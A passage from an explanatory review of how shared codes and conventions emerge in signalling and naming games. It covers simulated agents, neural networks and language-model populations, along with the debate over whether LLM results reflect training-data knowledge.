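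After three games, three agents had "wabu" and two had "tiko", but "tiko" won. Once all the agents have the same single word, it can no longer change.

Baronchelli and colleagues give a short proof that every population eventually agrees on one word. Whatever words the agents currently hold, one agent might happen to speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. The first conversation teaches the hearer the word if necessary, and the second makes both agents delete all their other words. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) games and is very unlikely, but its probability p is above zero. The chance that the population has still not agreed after k stretches of 2(N − 1) games is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

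The proof gives no useful estimate of the time, so they ran simulations. In a population of N = 1,000, about 500 different words are in use at the peak. For a long time nearly every conversation fails, with a success rate after t games of about 3t/N², or only 3% after 10,000 games. Then one word takes over quite suddenly. The number of games before this happens grows as N to the power 3/2, so a population 100 times larger needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. The length of the takeover grows more slowly, as N to the power 5/4, so it looks more abrupt in larger populations.

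The naming game is easier than Lewis's signalling game. When a conversation fails, the speaker can point to the object, so the hearer always finds out what the word was for. The agents also have so many possible words that two objects practically never get the same one, which rules out pooling. Any word would work for an object, so the population only has to settle on one. Like Barr's Stay–Switch simulations, the model therefore assumes a solution to the part of Lewis's problem that his players found hardest.

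Van Eecke and Beuls describe later experiments in Steels's tradition in which agents developed categories for colours, vowels and spatial relations, along with words for them. They also describe more recent experiments on word order and grammatical agreement.

### The economists' games reach machine learning

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, brought the signalling game to neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numerical weights. They wanted machines that could eventually talk with people, and thought that training on recorded text could not teach a machine to use words to get something done. They describe their game as a variation on Lewis's and cite Crawford and Sobel's model, Crawford's survey and Blume's 1998 experiment. Like the economists, they asked whether the players reach an equilibrium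 and whether its language is precise, vague or empty.

This reference game used 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as "cat" and "apple", from 20 broad categories. In every round the computer sampled pictures of two different concepts. The sender saw both, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a set of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the two pictures in random order and had to pick the target. Both networks earned 1 if the receiver was right and 0 if not.

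The sender and receiver had separate weights and learned only from these payoffs. The learning rule makes a choice more likely after it has led to success, much as Roth and Erev's rule does. The researchers trained the networks for 50,000 rounds, each on a batch of 32 games, and then tested them on new games.

One type of sender, called informed, had a design that encouraged it to compare the two pictures feature by feature. The other, called agnostic, was a general-purpose network. The informed senders succeeded 100% of the time and the agnostic ones 99%. But the agnostic senders used only two symbols, even when they had 100 available. The informed senders used all ten symbols when they had ten, and between 38 and 58 when they had 100.

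The researchers then measured how far objects that shared a symbol also shared a category, such as "mammal" or "weapon". The figure was 32% to 46% for the informed senders and 15% to 19% for symbols assigned at random. The agnostic sender's two symbols roughly separated living things from non-living ones. That distinction can't explain a success rate of 99%, because in many rounds both pictures show living things or both show non-living things. The symbols probably worked as comparisons, meaning something like "the one that looks more alive", which is enough when there are only two pictures.

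To push the networks towards general meanings, the researchers showed sender and receiver different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua to one and a Boston terrier to the other. The success rate stayed between 92% and 100%. The match with human categories rose by a few points, which the researchers took as a sign of more general meanings. This is weak evidence, because the margin over random assignment fell in three of the four settings that can be compared.

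Finally, they tried to tie the symbols to English. In half of its training rounds, the sender had to label pictures with their ordinary names, using the same 100 symbols. When a target belonged to one of the labelled classes, the sender then used the right name 47% of the time, against 1% by chance. The networks also trained on a different set of pictures, few of which showed any of the labelled objects. People who saw two of these pictures and the sender's word chose the right picture 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" chose a picture of the sea.

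### Codes that work but do not resemble language

Many researchers followed, and over the next few years they found that networks often communicate well using codes unlike any human language. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) describe several problems in *Emergent Communication*. Researchers could not interpret many of the codes, and codes with a regular structure did not always work better on new objects. Some codes were "anti-efficient", using long expressions for common things, which human languages tend to keep short.

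Rita and colleagues traced much of the trouble to pairs of networks that adapt too closely to each other. They split the pair's average error into two parts:

L = H(X | M) + D

Here H(X | M) is the uncertainty about the object X that remains after the best reading of the message M, and D measures how far the receiver's actual reading is from the best one. Suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern, and Revere considers land and sea equally likely. The message carries no information but Revere reads it correctly, so H is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and D is zero. If the sexton uses a perfect code but Revere assigns only 90% probability to the correct route, H is zero and D is 0.11.

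In their experiment, each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects. The networks trained on 4,000 of them and described those almost perfectly. On new objects, H stayed close to zero, so the messages still identified the object, but D grew because the receiver had learned the familiar messages rather than the code behind them. The sender had adapted to this receiver and ended up with a poor code. A fresh receiver trained on the sender's messages recovered only 58% of the attributes of new objects.

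Rita and colleagues then replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every adjustment to the sender, and stopped training each new receiver before it adapted too closely. The figure rose to 95%, and similar objects got more similar messages. This resembles Kirby's chains, where every learner was a newcomer and the language became easier to learn. In some tests with photographs, however, the new training helped without making the code more regular.

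The meaning of symbols can also depend on how the agents see. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained the visual part of their networks to treat objects of the same colour, size or shape as especially alike, and these biases shaped what the networks communicated. Communication also affected perception, since using a code that sorted objects by an attribute led the networks to represent that attribute more accurately.

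In the study with photographs, Lazaridou and colleagues call their players blank slates, but the players received each picture through a network that others had already trained to recognize objects by their human labels. The players started without words, but their input already reflected human categories such as cats and apples, so it is less surprising that their symbols partly followed those categories.

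### Language models in the naming game

In experiments with language models, the researcher describes the game in English instead of training the agents inside it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two randomly drawn copies each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy could see its last five interactions, and its instructions described a game between two players without mentioning a group. The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

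Populations of every model came to use a single letter. Three of the four models took about 15 rounds, with a round defined so that each agent plays about twice at most, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that chose among 26 letters. People had also reached agreement in a laboratory naming game in 2015. The letters stand for nothing, and neither player knows anything that the other needs to know. The game therefore tests how a convention spreads, as in Lewis's example of the telephone calls, and not how a signal gets a meaning.

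The letter that won was less arbitrary than Lewis's account would suggest. When the letter A was available, populations always chose it, because individual copies strongly preferred it from the start. But some letters won more often than others even when single copies had no preference. In a game with the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, which is not statistically different from chance. After a success it kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a failure it switched 97.3% of the time. By the third interaction it chose M 56% of the time. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%.

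Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It also affects how hard it is to overturn a convention. The researchers added agents that always played the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was 25% of the group. With the models it ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

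A small bias in individual agents has a more predictable effect in a larger population, much as a slightly weighted coin is more likely to land mostly on its favoured side over ten thousand tosses than over ten. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds such a bias to the simple naming game by letting an agent with two words on its list prefer one of them with a fixed probability. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports the results for language models on eleven pairs of words. Above a certain size, every population that agrees at all agrees on the same word. The threshold ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers could study such large groups because they did not have to query the model for each choice. An agent that remembers five interactions with two words can have 1,024 different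 full memories, so they could record how often a model picks each word in each case and use those frequencies to simulate the games. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses this method for agents in networks.

Under Lewis's definition, a word can be a convention even if its win was predictable, since he requires only that another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it. In some of these cases, everyone using the losing word is still a stable equilibrium, although no population starting from scratch reaches it.

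### Do the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the populations may have developed nothing, because the models may only be reproducing what they have learned about how people behave in coordination games. The published literature on these games is probably part of the models' training data. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the description of the game to 14 models, ten times each, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best choice.

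In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models believe they are facing a single partner. If each copy kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommend, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Prior knowledge also can't explain why a small minority can overturn a letter that has been working.

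The two-letter game supports the reply. If every agent kept its letter after a success and switched after a failure, two agents that clashed over Q and M would trade letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Pairs in Selten and Warglien's experiment kept failing for the same reason when both gave way. Agreement must therefore depend on how the models weigh several past interactions together. Barrie and Törnberg are probably right that the models know what kind of game they are playing, but that knowledge does not by itself produce the result.

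People also bring prior knowledge to these games. Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games. Some people in the 2015 experiment guessed that their partners were changing, but the models did not guess this when asked.

### Models and people as partners

Jones and colleagues also had GPT-5 play their tangram game, paired with itself and with people. They kept the rules the same and did not tell participants whether their partner was a person.

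| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first round | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct in the last rounds | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description at the end | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions that used only a comparison, such as "ice skater" | 68% | 5% | 24% |

The copies of GPT-5 developed something like a convention. They began far less accurately than people but were nearly perfect by the fourth round, and they repeated each other's wording more than people did. But their descriptions, which began at 58 words, hardly got shorter. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because producing words takes a model no effort. Weber and Camerer's players had a reason to be brief, because they earned less the longer they took.

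Mixed pairs did relatively badly. People described the figures with comparisons, while the model described their geometry. The model was also no more likely to reuse a description that its human partner had understood than one that had failed. In a second experiment the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions were then as long as human ones, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, but mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate than pairs of people. With the same instructions, two copies of the model did very well together. The researchers conclude that forming conventions is a property of the pair and that partners need to see the figures in a similar way. This agrees with the evidence that human pairs carry their agreements over to new tangrams.

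### A signalling game with a notebook

In the games with tangrams, the messages were in English. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, came closer to Lewis's game by allowing only strings of letters. The eight objects were each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, the sender saw four of them and described the target, and the receiver picked one of the four, so a random guess was right 25% of the time. Both players were GPT-5.4 mini, and both learned the true target after each round.

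The researchers varied what the players could remember. Every player saw the last 20 rounds. Some could also keep a private notebook that they rewrote after every round, some had a ten-slot list they could edit, and some saw a public table of the messages that had worked. With 27 possible messages, accuracy in the last 50 rounds was 83% with the public table, about 65% with a notebook or with no aid, and around 50% with the slots, which filled up with outdated entries. The public table's advantage parallels the one that the population history gave groups in the 1998 experiment. The notebook helped when there were instead 25 messages of two letters each. Players with notebooks then reached 87%, compared with 75% for those without.

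With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, accuracy averaged only 54%, and runs either succeeded or got stuck. If the sender used one message for two objects, another message went unused, and the players rarely began using it. According to Pawlowitsch's theory, such a code cannot last in an evolving population, but the theory doesn't specify how long it takes to disappear, and 200 rounds were evidently too few. Players could fix these codes more easily when there were more messages than objects.

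Most codes were lists that gave each object its own string of letters. One sender wrote down a compositional code with separate letters for red, blue, small, circle and square, but such codes were rare, as among Selten and Warglien's human pairs. Senders with notebooks also sometimes changed the meaning of a message that the receiver had already learned. Talebirad and colleagues used one small model and ran most settings only one to three times, so the differences they report are tentative.

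### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the engineer's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, a bias and both players' payoffs, and sent one message. A statistical program played the minister, using all the messages to infer what each one implied about the state. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the state that the messages removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), averaged over seven models because the eighth often broke the required format.

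| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts and as happens with people, but they still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Most messages were the state plus the bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 sent 0.62 when the state was 0.50. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

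This is over-communication of the kind that Cai and Wang found in people, and their level-1 senders also added the bias. But the comparison is uneven, because the models never played with a bias of 0.25 or more, where the only equilibrium is babbling. A bias of 0.12 corresponds to 1.2 on Cai and Wang's scale of five states, and at 1.2 people's messages also followed the state closely.

The program that played the minister also made honesty a good policy. It learned to subtract the bias, so it always found the true state. At a bias of 0.12, the model lost only 0.014, compared with the 0.050 it would have lost in the equilibrium with two intervals. A sender who expected this correction could have done better by exaggerating twice as much, but the models sent single messages and received no feedback on the minister's responses.

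Hasani Balyani and colleagues next told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. Four newer models, which reason at length before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the four others almost never did. So some models can produce the equilibrium, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the formula for the boundaries is in many textbooks. When the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to the correct ones more than occasionally, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

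### What a model has before the first round

Crawford worried about people bringing a common language into the laboratory. A language model already knows several languages, and has also learned descriptions of the games themselves. Talebirad's experiment even instructed the sender to give different objects different codes and to reuse them, and the receiver to learn the sender's conventions. Blume's players had to discover for themselves that doing so was useful. When two language models agree on a string for a small red circle, they already have meanings for "small", "red" and "circle", and only attach a new label to them.

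Copies of one model also have more in common than any two people. Two copies of GPT-5 meet Lewis's condition of reasoning alike from the same background almost by definition. A shared preference for a letter can therefore act as a focal point that no human group would have, as it did in the populations that always chose A. Blume's scrambled labels would remove this advantage, since each copy would see its own private symbols. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the order of the letters for each agent, but every agent saw the same letters.

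For these reasons, the experiments with language models are useful evidence about how something that already has a language adapts it to a partner or a group, but weak evidence about how meaning could begin. Simpler agents, such as urns and naming-game agents, are more informative about that because they start without a language. They show that repeating what worked, or dropping what did not, can be enough to produce a shared code. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that nobody has written about, or strictly controlling their training data. A new game would remove the models' knowledge of the experiment but not their knowledge of English. A model trained without any human language would have no language at the start, like the networks of 2016.
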